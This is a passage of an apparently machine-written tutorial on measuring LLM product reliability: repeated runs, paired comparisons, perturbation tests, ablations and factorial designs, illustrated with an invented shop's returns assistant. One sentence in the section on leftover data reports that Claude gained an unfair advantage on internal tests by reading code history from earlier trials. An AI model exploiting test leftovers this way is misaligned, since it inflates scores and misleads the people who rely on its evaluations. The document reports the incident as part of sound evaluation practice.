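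A clustered standard error corrects this by treating all trials of one task as a group. The shop averages the five results for each task and computes the standard error from those 200 averages, which gives 1.7 points. Tasks that closely resemble each other should also be grouped. If ten of the shop's tasks are versions of the same complaint about a kettle, for example, the assistant will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong.

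### Comparing two releases task by task

To choose between the current release and the candidate, the shop can run both on the same tasks and subtract their scores task by task. This is a paired comparison. Jarmak gives the variance of the average difference as:

(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B) / N

Here A and B are the two releases' scores on each task. The covariance is positive when both releases tend to score low on the same tasks, and subtracting it removes much of the uncertainty due to task difficulty.

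Suppose the candidate has the same two variances as the current release, and the tasks' pass probabilities correlate at 0.8 between the releases. With one run per task, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points if the shop ignores the pairing and 2.2 if it uses it. With five runs per task, the paired standard error falls to 1.3. The extra runs cut the error by 40%, compared with 20% for a single release's score on new tasks, because pairing has already removed most of the between-task variance. The smallest gap the shop can reliably detect, again 2.80 times the standard error, is about 6 points with one run and just under 4 with five.

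*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found this pattern across many benchmarks. In paired comparisons, within-task variation was usually larger than between-task variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that solve about half the problems would have to differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to distinguish them. Pairing and averaging over many answers reduced this to 2 to 4 points. On another coding benchmark, within-task variation was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and between-task variation was larger at 0.2, which fits the small benefit that Zhou and colleagues found at 0.3.

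Pairing works only if both releases get the same task. Jarmak rejected one of her own experiment designs because one system received a modified copy of the code and the other received the original. The shop has to give both releases the same order records, policy text and date.

McNemar's test is the standard choice for comparing pass or fail results from one run of each release. It counts only the tasks on which the releases differ. Suppose the candidate passes 186 tasks against the current release's 180, having fixed 14 failures and broken 8 tasks that used to pass. If the releases were equally good, each of these 22 changes would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would then occur about 29% of the time, so the 6-task lead is weak evidence that the candidate is better. Two runs of the current release alone would differ on about 16 tasks. The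 shop should still read the 8 broken tasks, since any of them could be a serious regression.

A single run can be misleading, as a test of a real retrieval product shows. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of several cooperating agents that answers questions from Korean policy reports. In the first run on 100 questions, the system beat three simpler versions of itself by 0.14 to 0.19 on a correctness scale from 0 to 2. In the next two runs, its leads were between 0.00 and 0.11. When the researchers averaged the three runs and compared the versions question by question, the confidence intervals for all three leads included zero.

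### When nothing fails

Some failures, such as a refund to the wrong person, are so serious that the shop hopes to see none. If 200 trials produce no such refund, the true rate could still be above zero. If each trial fails with probability q, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 200 clean trials, the bound is 1.5%, so a shop that pays 10,000 refunds a month could still be sending up to 150 of them to the wrong person. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take 3,000 clean trials.

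When n is small, the 3/n approximation overstates the upper bound on the failure rate. With 10 clean trials it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%. Repeating the same tasks helps less than the formula implies. Five clean runs of 200 tasks make 1,000 trials, but some failures may occur only in situations the tasks don't cover. For example, if refunds are misdirected only when two customers share a name, and no task includes such a pair, repeating the suite will never reveal the error. For new customers, the safer bound is still 3/200 rather than 3/1,000.

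### Consistent errors and shared faults

Repeated runs measure consistency, and a product can be consistently wrong. If the assistant reads an outdated policy page and the grader uses the same page, every trial passes and pass^5 is 100%, while customers get wrong answers. Consistent failure is easier to notice, but the cause could be the model, the task or the grader. Anthropic advises that when a strong model fails a task in all of many trials, a broken task or grader is a more likely cause than an incapable model.

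All the formulas above also assume that trials of the same task are independent, but a shared fault breaks this assumption. If the test copy of the payment system goes down for ten minutes, dozens of trials fail together, and the score drops by far more than expected from the standard error. Before calculating reliability, *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* excludes trials whose logs show signs such as a crashed test environment, exhausted API credit or an agent that made no tool calls.

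A product team should exclude a trial only when the test setup caused the fault, and should report how many trials it excluded. For example, if a shop's order lookup times out for customers too, the timeout is part of the product's behavior and the trial should count as a failure.

Data left over from earlier trials can raise or lower scores. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the code history from previous trials. In the shop's case, a refund from the first trial might remain in the test database. The assistant would then correctly refuse to pay it again in the second trial, and the grader would mark the refusal as a failure. Resetting the database before every trial prevents this. The shop should also turn off any cache that stores replies, since five copies of one stored reply would look like perfect consistency.

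## Perturbing the input

Repeated runs send the returns assistant the same message many times, but real customers word their requests differently, misspell things and leave out details. In a perturbation test, the shop changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the assistant's behavior, often no effect at all. Comparing the assistant's behavior with and without the change can expose errors even when nobody has written down the right answer.

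### Metamorphic relations

Most tests compare an output with the right answer, so someone has to supply the right answer for every input. In 1998 T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing, which checks the outputs for related inputs against each other. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives squaring as an example. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,391 still knows that −7,391 must have the same square.

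A rule like this is called a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a condition on two or more inputs and their outputs that any correct program must satisfy. The tester starts with a source input, changes it to produce a follow-up input, and runs the program on both. If the outputs break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which.

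Suppose a customer of the invented shop wants to return an unused lamp that cost €40 and arrived 10 days ago, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. The shop could test these relations:

| Change to the input | Correct effect |
|---|---|
| Misspell a few words | None |
| Reword the request | None |
| Supply the order record as CSV (a plain-text table) instead of JSON | None |
| Reorder the retrieved policy passages | None |
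| Move the delivery date to 40 days ago | The refund becomes a refusal |
| Change the price to €60 | The refund becomes €60 |
| Empty the order record | The assistant asks for the order number |

The shop needs some relations that require the answer to change, because an assistant that approved every refund would pass all the others. Date changes are most useful near the limit, such as from 30 days to 31.

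### Running a perturbation test

The team first chooses its relations. Terragni's group found 191 in published work on language tasks, but Terragni advises teams to start with five to ten that are specific to their system.

Next, the shop generates the variants. Code can insert typos, and a language model can write paraphrases. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that offers 68 changes and applies them one at a time, so that a tester can tell which change had an effect. The shop's typo generator should leave order numbers, dates and prices alone, because changing a digit can change the right answer.

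The shop then checks that the meaning is unchanged, and the result depends on the question it asks. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a judge to check whether the original answer was still correct, and found only five failures among 2,400 questions with typos, missing small words, or split or merged words. Tran's judge decided whether two texts meant the same thing, and accepted only 74% of word-level changes but 100% of formatting changes. The useful check for the shop is whether the policy still requires the same action, since rewording "I wore these shoes once" as "I've worn these shoes" may remove a detail that the policy depends on.

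The shop runs the original and the variant with the same policy, order record and date, unless the relation changes one of them, and then compares the results. Code can compare the action and the amount exactly, but comparing two written replies requires a judge or a similarity measure, and both make mistakes.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) automated this procedure for four language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. In one test, the passage said that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question was which features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", which was correct given the passage. After the tool added random spaces, the answer changed to "cirque", and the tool reported a violation without having the right answer to compare against.

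Across about 560,000 tests of three older models, outputs broke the relation being tested 18% of the time on average. The researchers inspected 937 of these violations, and about 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms, for example because the change had altered the meaning or because both answers were acceptable. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task. A team should therefore read a sample of violations for each relation before it relies on the failure rate.

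### Typos and paraphrases

Romanou and colleagues measured how much perturbations lower scores on well-known benchmarks. They tested four kinds: word-level changes such as typos and extra spaces, padding at the start and end of the prompt, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases written by GPT-4o. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six multiple-choice benchmarks for the two commercial models.

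| Change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| Typos | 74.4 | 64.7 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 72.2 | 69.5 |
| Quotation marks as padding | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| Three kinds of paraphrase | 78.3 to 78.7 | 68.3 to 69.4 |

Typos lowered Claude's score by about 4 points and GPT-5's by about 9, while paraphrases had almost no effect on Claude's score and lowered GPT-5's by about 5. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better in normal use. The typo setting was also harsh, affecting about half of all words.

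The study's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, comes from a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. Padding the prompt with quotation marks cut its average accuracy roughly in half, from 43.5% to 21.9%.

A single change also altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places. Because each condition was run only once, some of those swaps might have happened without any change to the input.

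The study also splits the variance of the results in two, as Zhou and colleagues did for repeated runs, but with versions of a question in place of runs:

total variance = variance of the questions' average scores + average variance within a question

A question adds to the second term only if the model gets some versions right and others wrong. The second term made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each version was run only once, so the second term also includes the within-task variance that repeated runs measure. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat their figure as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. The figure also depends on the changes they chose, since harsher changes would raise it.

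### Newer models and real tasks

Typos still affect newer models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a typo in one word in ten. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and with extended reasoning it fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. They attribute the damage to typos breaking familiar words into unusual tokens. Filler words such as "um", which leave the other tokens intact, did almost no harm to the open-weight models they tested.

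On arithmetic problems, most failures involved numbers. A typo in a number can change the correct answer, so some of these failures may not be model errors.

Other studies found smaller effects. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) found that heavy typing errors in French lowered six models' scores by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested a task closer to the shop's, working out what a user wants from a short message. Typos reduced accuracy the most, while writing everything in lowercase had no measurable effect. Qwen2 7B was the most accurate model on clean messages but lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typos as Qwen2.5 7B, so a team that chose by clean accuracy alone would have picked a model that was sensitive to typos.

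The effect of paraphrasing also depends on the task. Rabanser and colleagues found that most leading models coped well with paraphrased instructions in simulated customer service, but several did much worse on GAIA, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. They suggest that a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, which limits the damage from a misreading. The returns assistant probably benefits from this too.

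*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as agents, including the most recent ones. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Claude Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. On tasks using ordinary software tools, both lost about 4 points. These figures don't measure sensitivity to wording alone, because some of the changes removed necessary information or replaced it with false information. When information was missing, the agent was supposed to ask for it.

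Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, so the results for individual models are rough. But the researchers also read 30 failures by another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and found that it rarely flagged the altered input as suspect. The shop should therefore test how its assistant handles an empty order record as well as typos.

### The same document in another format

Many products accept files, and the same content can arrive in several formats. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the file-upload services of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. They took 250 cases from each of four tasks, including medical questions and credit decisions, and saved every case as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV. Each service processed each file three times, for a total of 48,000 runs.

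On average, the decision changed with the input format in 41% of cases. CSV did worst overall. On a set of patient records, average accuracy was 93% with plain text and 68% with CSV, and the Alibaba service's accuracy fell by 56 points. In one example, the OpenAI service correctly gave two patients equal priority when their details were in plain text. When the same details were in CSV, it factored in their jobs and put one patient first.

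Similar averages can hide these changes. On the medical questions, the Anthropic service scored 55% with Markdown and 57% with JSON, yet its decisions differed between formats in 16% of cases. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. Tran saw the same pattern when swapping easily confused words in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy barely moved for any model, but around 50 answers changed for each.

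Run-to-run variation probably explains only a small part of the differences between formats. On the two tasks where the researchers tried it, taking a majority vote over the three runs reduced the disagreement by about 7 points, from about 44%. Changing the format helped much more. On the patient records, the OpenAI service was right 70% of the time with CSV and 99% with Markdown.

The models behind these services, such as GPT-4o, are old, so current services may do better. The shop can avoid much of the problem by using code to convert every order record to one format it has tested.

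### The excess flip rate

A flip is a change in a task's verdict between two trials. The returns assistant flips even when its input stays the same. If a task passes with probability p, two trials disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and averaging this over the shop's 200 tasks gives 8%. Suppose the shop rewords every request and 11% of verdicts flip. Most of those flips would have happened anyway, so the figure to report is the excess:

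excess flip rate = flip rate with the change − flip rate on a plain rerun = 11% − 8% = 3 points

In a single comparison, this is 22 flips against 16. The excess has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Several reruns and paraphrases of each task would give a more precise estimate.

Simple subtraction can still mislead if the change makes the product more or less consistent. In the format study, the OpenAI service made the same decision in all three runs for over 95% of patient records in plain text, but for only 14% in CSV. To allow for this, the shop can rerun the variants as well and subtract the average of the two rerun rates. If a task passes with probability p in its original form and q in its changed form, this gives:

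p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [ p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) ] = (p − q)²

The result, averaged over tasks, is zero only if the change leaves every task's chance of passing the same.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared agents' results over repeated runs in an unchanged computer environment with their results after cosmetic changes to it. With the changes, the share of tasks that a Claude agent completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%, a statistically significant drop. For an agent using the Kimi model, the share stayed at about 36%. Without the repeated runs in the unchanged environment, Kimi's many inconsistent results could have looked like sensitivity to the changes.

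A team has to measure this baseline for its own product. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), about 5.4% of results changed between two runs, but the number of changes per model ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Sometimes a paraphrase is a better baseline than a plain rerun. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the assistant treats customers differently depending on their names. Changing the name also changes the wording, and any change of wording may cause flips. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that switching the patient's gender in medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not by itself evidence of bias.

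They also tested two Llama models on decisions about patients' care. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than the variation between repeated runs, but 12 of those 14 were no longer significant when compared with paraphrases. The paraphrases have to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because the flip rate can depend on how much text changes. On one type of decision, it rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens went from 5% to 60%.

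The shop should therefore compare its name changes with equally small changes in wording. Even then, finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that names have no effect, particularly with only 200 tasks.

### Is the grader too strict?

Some reported sensitivity comes from graders that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions for each benchmark. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2's score under a common automatic scoring method ranged from 25% to 90% across the versions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge assessed whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Rankings of the open-weight models also became much more consistent. On mathematics problems, where the scoring code already recognized equivalent answers,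 the choice of grader made little difference.

Strict grading may also explain part of Llama 3.1 8B's losses in Brittlebench, which accepted only answers inside a particular tag. When the prompt included worked examples, padding it with quotation marks reduced the model's score to 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would score at least 20%, so the grader probably could not read an answer in many of the replies.

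But Hua and colleagues' own human labels show that better grading doesn't remove the problem. People graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and only 73% of the questions got consistently right or consistently wrong answers across all 12 versions. On a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. The average score can stay almost constant while many individual answers change, which matters to a customer who receives only one answer.

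A strict grader can also be the right choice for a product. If rewording a request brings back the "40 euros" error, the trial should fail, even though a person would understand the amount. The shop should grade the action with the same parser the live product uses, and have a judge assess the reply.

### What perturbation can't find

Like repeated runs, perturbation misses consistent errors, such as a wrong return period taken from an outdated policy page. Four tasks in the shop's suite always fail, and they will pass every test that checks whether the result stays the same, unless a change to the input happens to fix them. The shop therefore still needs tasks with known right answers. Cho and colleagues found that metamorphic tests caught some faults that labeled tests missed, and they recommend using both.

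The variants may also differ from what customers write. Few customers misspell half their words, and paraphrases from a language model are often tidier than the originals. The two Llama 3.1 models in Brittlebench scored about 2 to 3 points higher on paraphrased questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest the rewording may have made the questions easier by standardizing the language.

Real messages can also contain several problems at once. When the researchers combined pairs of changes on one benchmark, Qwen3 8B's accuracy fell by as much as 45%, far more than under any single change. The shop could collect real messages that ask for the same thing, remove personal details, and run them against the same order record. This would test how the product handles the typos, missing details and mixed complaints that its customers send.

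## Removing components

Ablation removes one component of the product and reruns the same suite, unlike perturbation, which changes what the customer sends. The component might be a line of the prompt, the policy search, the order lookup, a memory (notes the product keeps from earlier conversations) or a second model call that checks the first one's work. The component was helping if the score falls and doing harm if it rises, as it might without the long paragraph on gift returns.

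Components that make a system worse are common enough to be worth looking for. *POIROT* (2026) tested a procedure in which a team of agents votes on which of them caused a failure. Averaged over nine pairings of model and benchmark, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when each agent first assessed its own part, fell by 12.9 when the agents then shared those assessments, and rose by 0.4 after a final round of questioning. The full procedure never did significantly better than self-assessment alone, and it did significantly worse in four of the nine pairings.

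### Keeping everything else the same

An ablation isolates a component's effect only if nothing else changes. The shop has to test with and without the component on the same order records and date, as it does when comparing two releases, and also keep the model version, settings and number of permitted retries the same. But removing a component can itself change something else. Removing a checking agent also removes a model call, and an extra call can improve results regardless of what it contains. For example, if a product passes a task 80% of the time and can detect when it has failed, a second independent attempt raises the pass rate to 1 − 0.2², or 96%.

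Jarmak therefore recommends comparing any elaborate system with two cheap baselines: a single direct call to the model, and a call with one retry. The retry must depend on a signal available in the live product, such as a parser error. If the test code retries whenever the grader marks an answer wrong, it uses information that the live product doesn't have. A checking agent is worth keeping if it performs better than a retry that costs about the same.

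When the component is memory, an agent with written lessons from past tasks may beat one without them simply because it has more information. Jarmak suggests also testing a third version, which gets the raw transcripts of those tasks instead of the lessons. If it does as well as the version with lessons, writing the lessons added nothing.

The component also has to be active during the test. One task in Jarmak's own benchmark looked perfect for testing a tool, but the agent took 41 turns and never called it. She dropped the task from the comparison because the two versions were in effect the same. A team should set a rule for dropping such tasks before it looks at the results, or it may drop the ones with unfavorable results. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to changes in an agent's harness, accepting a change only if the new part was triggered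 according to the logs.

### When to use a placeholder

Deleting a long paragraph also shortens the prompt. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew longer, even when the models could find all the relevant information. If removing the gift paragraph helps, the reason might be that the paragraph gave bad advice or that it was long.

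Replacing a component with a placeholder of equal length helps show whether accuracy fell because the content was missing or because the prompt was shorter. *PsyAgent* (2026) describes agents that play a character from a psychological profile. Accuracy was 72.2% with the profile in the prompt and 55.2% without it. With a mismatched profile of almost exactly the same length, accuracy was 55.7%, so the shorter prompt does not explain the drop. However, the mismatched profile may itself have lowered accuracy by misleading the model.

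*Form, Not Content?* (2026) addresses this problem by using two placeholders. One keeps the structure of the original text but has no content, and the other has realistic content taken from a different task. If the two give different scores, the choice of placeholder affects the result.

Blank space is a poor placeholder for removed text. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, padded multiple-choice questions to about 4,000 tokens for a small Qwen model. Accuracy was 59.1% without padding, 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. In a separate test of finding one fact in a long input, most of the models lost almost no accuracy when the added text was neutral, but lost most of it when the text contradicted the fact. These models had at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones most products use. Still, a placeholder for the gift paragraph should probably be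 ordinary prose on an unrelated subject, with nothing that could be mistaken for a returns rule.

To decide whether to delete the paragraph, the shop should test the prompt without it, because customers would get that shorter prompt. The shop needs to replace the paragraph with a placeholder only if it wants to know why the paragraph matters.

### Testing retrieval

For retrieval, replacing the passages is more informative than switching the search off. Suppose the shop runs its suite with four different sets of passages in the prompt:

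| Passages in the prompt | Pass rate (invented) |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Irrelevant ones, such as furniture rules for a kettle | 41% |
| Those the search finds | 90% |
| Ideal ones, chosen by the policy expert | 94% |

Without passages, the model has to guess from its general knowledge of how shops work, so the search adds 42 points. A perfect search would raise the success rate only from 90% to about 94%. The 6% of tasks that fail even with ideal passages have some other cause, such as the model misreading the policy, a bad order record or a faulty grader. Irrelevant passages do harm, lowering the success rate to 7 points below what the model achieves with no passages.

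Replacing the passages also gives a fairer comparison than observing when the search succeeds or fails on its own. In Huyut's simulated bank, models broke more rules when the search found no relevant section, but those cases may also have been harder. Here, every set of passages is tested on the same 200 tasks.

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 failures that better search would not have fixed, because the right passage was already in the prompt. In most of them, the reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage. The largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, refused to answer in 24% of its failures.

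Removing a component can require a change to the prompt, which can make the results hard to compare. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small Llama model on 37 questions, mostly about famous people and places. The model answered 83.7% correctly without passages and 77.6% with the passages its search found. With irrelevant passages it scored 0%, because it replied in all 147 trials that it lacked the information. Fasolino had instructed it to answer only from the passages, but had to drop this instruction when there were none. The instruction may therefore explain part of the 6-point gap. The model was also following it when it replied that it lacked the information, which would often be the right behavior for a returns assistant.

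Real searches tend to return good and bad passages together, so a fifth version could add one wrong passage to the ideal ones. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), this lowered answer quality by 13.5% on questions that needed three facts and 14.4% on those that needed four. Liu's results suggest that the most damaging addition for the shop would be an old policy page with a different return period.

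### Two safeguards that overlap

Suppose the assistant has two safeguards against refunding late returns. A line in the prompt tells the model to check the delivery date, and a checking agent reviews every refund before it goes out. The full product scores 90%, and removing either safeguard alone lowers the score to 89%. Removing both lowers it to 75%, a loss of 15 points rather than the 2 a developer might expect from the separate results, because when only one safeguard is removed, the other still catches most of the errors it would have caught.

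The interaction measures how far the combined effect departs from the sum of the separate ones:

interaction = both − first only − second only + neither = 90 − 89 − 89 + 75 = −13 points

Either safeguard alone adds 14 points to the bare product. If their effects added up, the two together would add 28, but they add 15, so the interaction is −13 points. An interaction is negative when components add less together than the sum of their separate effects, because they overlap or interfere with each other, and positive when they add more.

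*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found the same kind of overlap inside a small language model, GPT-2. Some of its parts are backups that take over when the main ones are missing. Removing main and backup parts together did far more damage than the separate removals did in total, while for randomly chosen parts the two amounts were about the same.

Components that address different errors are less likely to overlap. Wang and colleagues removed three parts of an agent that runs simulated science experiments: cards with task knowledge, checks on its actions, and a memory of what it had already observed. Removing them one at a time lowered the score by 20.2, 14.8 and 14.3 points, which add up to 49.3, and removing all three together lowered it by 47.5. The researchers also counted the specific error that each part was meant to prevent. Without the action checks, for example, the agent took a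 forbidden action in 30 tasks instead of none. Counts like these help explain why a score fell, which the score alone doesn't show.

Removing one component can do more harm than removing two. In *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026), an agent had one channel for learning facts from its results and another for learning skills. Its success rate fell by 6.0 points without the fact channel, by 2.8 without the skill channel and by only 3.5 without both. The drop without both was 5.3 points smaller than the sum of the two separate drops. With 600 attempts per version, the standard error of this interaction would be about 4 points if the attempts were independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

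Interactions are harder to measure than ordinary differences because they combine the errors of four scores instead of two. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many runs of each version as detecting an equally large difference between two versions. For the shop's suite, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.8 points with one run of each version, which is small enough to establish an interaction of −13 points but not one of −4.

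*Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) reports an interaction of +2.1 points on 500 software issues, with three runs per version. If that agent's scores varied between runs as much as those in Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the interaction's standard error would be about 1.7 points, and the result would be weak evidence that planning and memory reinforce each other.

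### Factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of components. Two components give four versions, and each additional component doubles the number. Four components give 16 versions, so running the shop's 200 tasks five times on each version would take 16,000 trials. Removing the four components one at a time takes five versions, including the full product, and 5,000 trials.

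A fractional design tests a chosen subset of the possible combinations of components. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one to study four optional components of a coding agent that writes input files for a geology simulator. It tested eight of the 16 combinations, selected so that each component was present in four and absent in four. All eight results therefore contribute to the estimate of each component's effect. Retrieval lowered the score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest effect of any component on those tasks.

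With only eight versions, the shop can't tell some interactions apart, such as one between retrieval and the final file check and one between memory and the checking tool. The shop can start with fewer versions by removing the components one at a time and then all at once. If the joint loss is much larger than the sum of the separate losses, the shop can test pairs. This comparison can still miss interactions that cancel each other out.

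The candidate release, with its new model and shorter prompt, needs only a two-by-two design. Suppose the shop gets these pass rates:

| | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 90% | 92% |
| New model | 95% | 93% |

The candidate is 3 points better than the current release, but the new model with the old prompt would be even better. Shortening the prompt helps the current model but hurts the new one, so the interaction is −4 points. With five runs of each version, the standard error for this suite would be about 1.3 points, so the shop could take the interaction seriously.

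In *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision*, Raj (2026) used the same design to separate the effect of a model from the effect of the system around it. Ten raters first gave a plain GPT-5 chatbot an average of 1.23 out of 5. They gave an average of 4.08 to a system that combined the smaller GPT-4o-mini with search, output checks and human approval. Swapping the two models showed that most of the advantage came from the surrounding system. However, only five people rated the swapped versions, and the criteria favored features that the plain chatbot lacked.

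Prompt instructions can interact as well. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) tested 27 combinations of output format, persona and urgency on 164 programming problems with five models, for 22,140 trials. GPT-4o-mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no extra instructions. Based on the separate effects of asking for JSON, assigning an expert persona and stressing the task's importance, it should have solved 85.4% with all three. It solved 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points. The two GPT-4.1 models did not show this pattern, so the shop should repeat its prompt ablations when it changes models.

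For GPT-4o-mini, all eight combinations of three instructions fell short of the prediction. This is weaker confirmation than eight independent results would be, because every prediction used the same single run without instructions. An error in that run counts twice in each interaction, so if the run scored 3 points too low by chance, all eight interactions would look 6 points worse than they are.

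### One line in Claude Code's prompt

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an ablation that led the company to reverse a change it had released in Claude Code, its coding agent. In spring 2026, Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Developers added a line to the prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the line with the new model on April 16.

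Users were already complaining about Claude Code's quality, partly because of two earlier changes unrelated to this line. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20, four days after releasing it.

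A single fall among many evaluations is weak evidence, because with enough evaluations some will fall by chance. Suppose the line had no effect on any of 20 evaluations. By the usual 5% rule, each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. Seeing the same fall in the second model makes the evidence much stronger. If chance affects each model independently, the probability that both fall significantly is 0.025² for any one evaluation, or about 1.2% across all 20. But Anthropic was testing several lines, and with ten lines that probability rises to 12%.

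These numbers are only illustrations. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations or lines it tested, how many runs produced the 3% figure, or whether the drops were statistically significant. Repeating the evaluation that showed the drop with fresh runs would be a much better test, since a chance drop would be unlikely to recur. The repeat would probably also show a smaller drop, because the largest of many drops tends to be exaggerated by chance.

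Reversing the change was still reasonable. The line was meant to save words, so removing it risked little more than wordier output, while keeping it risked worse code for every user. A company can require less evidence to undo a recent change than to claim it knows what the change did. Anthropic also says that the line was harmful in combination with other prompt changes. Removing it from the finished prompt therefore measures its effect alongside those changes, and it might have been harmless without them.

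The broader set of evaluations probably mattered more than the line-by-line method, since the drop appeared in only one evaluation. Anthropic now plans to run a broad suite on each model for every prompt change and to continue the ablations.

### A placebo ablation

A team can measure how much a score might differ by chance by removing a component that can't affect it. *CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) did this with a system of four agents for diagnosing rare diseases. The first agent ranks the possible diseases. The other three comment on the ranking, suggest a further test and write a summary, but they can't change the order. Chen removed each of the three in turn and reran the system on 624 patients, once with a list of 10 candidate diseases and once with 30.

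The share of patients whose disease was ranked first changed by between −1.76 and +2.40 points, when it should have stayed the same. The first agent runs at a temperature of 0.3, so each rerun produced slightly different rankings. None of the six changes was statistically significant, but the largest came close (p = 0.063), and a less careful researcher might have concluded that the summary-writing agent was harming the results.

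The six changes were typically about 1.4 points. On these patients, a real ablation would have to move a single-run score by nearly 3 points to stand out from the noise. Six results give only a rough estimate, and another product will have a different amount of noise. Chen recommends that anyone who publishes an ablation also report how much the unchanged system's score varies between reruns, and check whether the component can affect the score.

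The shop could run a placebo by switching off the code that displays citations to the customer. That code runs after the refund has gone to the payment system. Plain reruns would show the same random variation, but a placebo also tests the procedure for removing components. If that procedure accidentally changes the date or drops another part of the prompt, the score will change by more than it does between plain reruns.

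### Harms and benefits that no task exercises

An ablation shows only what a component does on the tasks in the suite. *AURA* (2026) reports that removing parts of an agent made no measurable difference on routine actions such as "sleeping at home at 6 AM", which would pass any reasonable check. On factual questions, the same design raised the score from 0.07 to 0.64. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) found that removing one component of a system for improving harnesses made little difference on a tool-calling benchmark but erased most of the gain on two sets of customer-service tasks.

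Easy tasks can also hide a component's main benefit. On Ho and colleagues' 17 easier tasks, the best combination of components scored only 0.011 higher than the plain agent. On ten harder tasks, the plain agent occasionally produced a file that the simulator could not read, which scored zero. Several combinations with automatic checks scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than the plain agent on these harder tasks, mostly because they prevented such failures.

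Rare events are the hardest case. Suppose a line in the shop's prompt forbids refunds to a card other than the one the customer paid with, and one customer in 1,000 asks for this. A random sample of 200 messages has an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of containing no such request. If it contains none, deleting the line would leave the score unchanged, and a developer trying to shorten the prompt might conclude that the line can go. Even if two of the 200 tasks involved another card, deleting the line could change the score by at most 1 point, which is less than the noise in a single run.

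The shop should therefore write a group of tasks where the line applies and report their results separately. If the assistant passes 19 of 20 such tasks with the line and 4 of 20 without it, the line clearly helps. The shop can check live logs to see how often customers make such requests, and weigh that against the cost of sending money to the wrong card.

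## Parsing outputs and checking them against a schema

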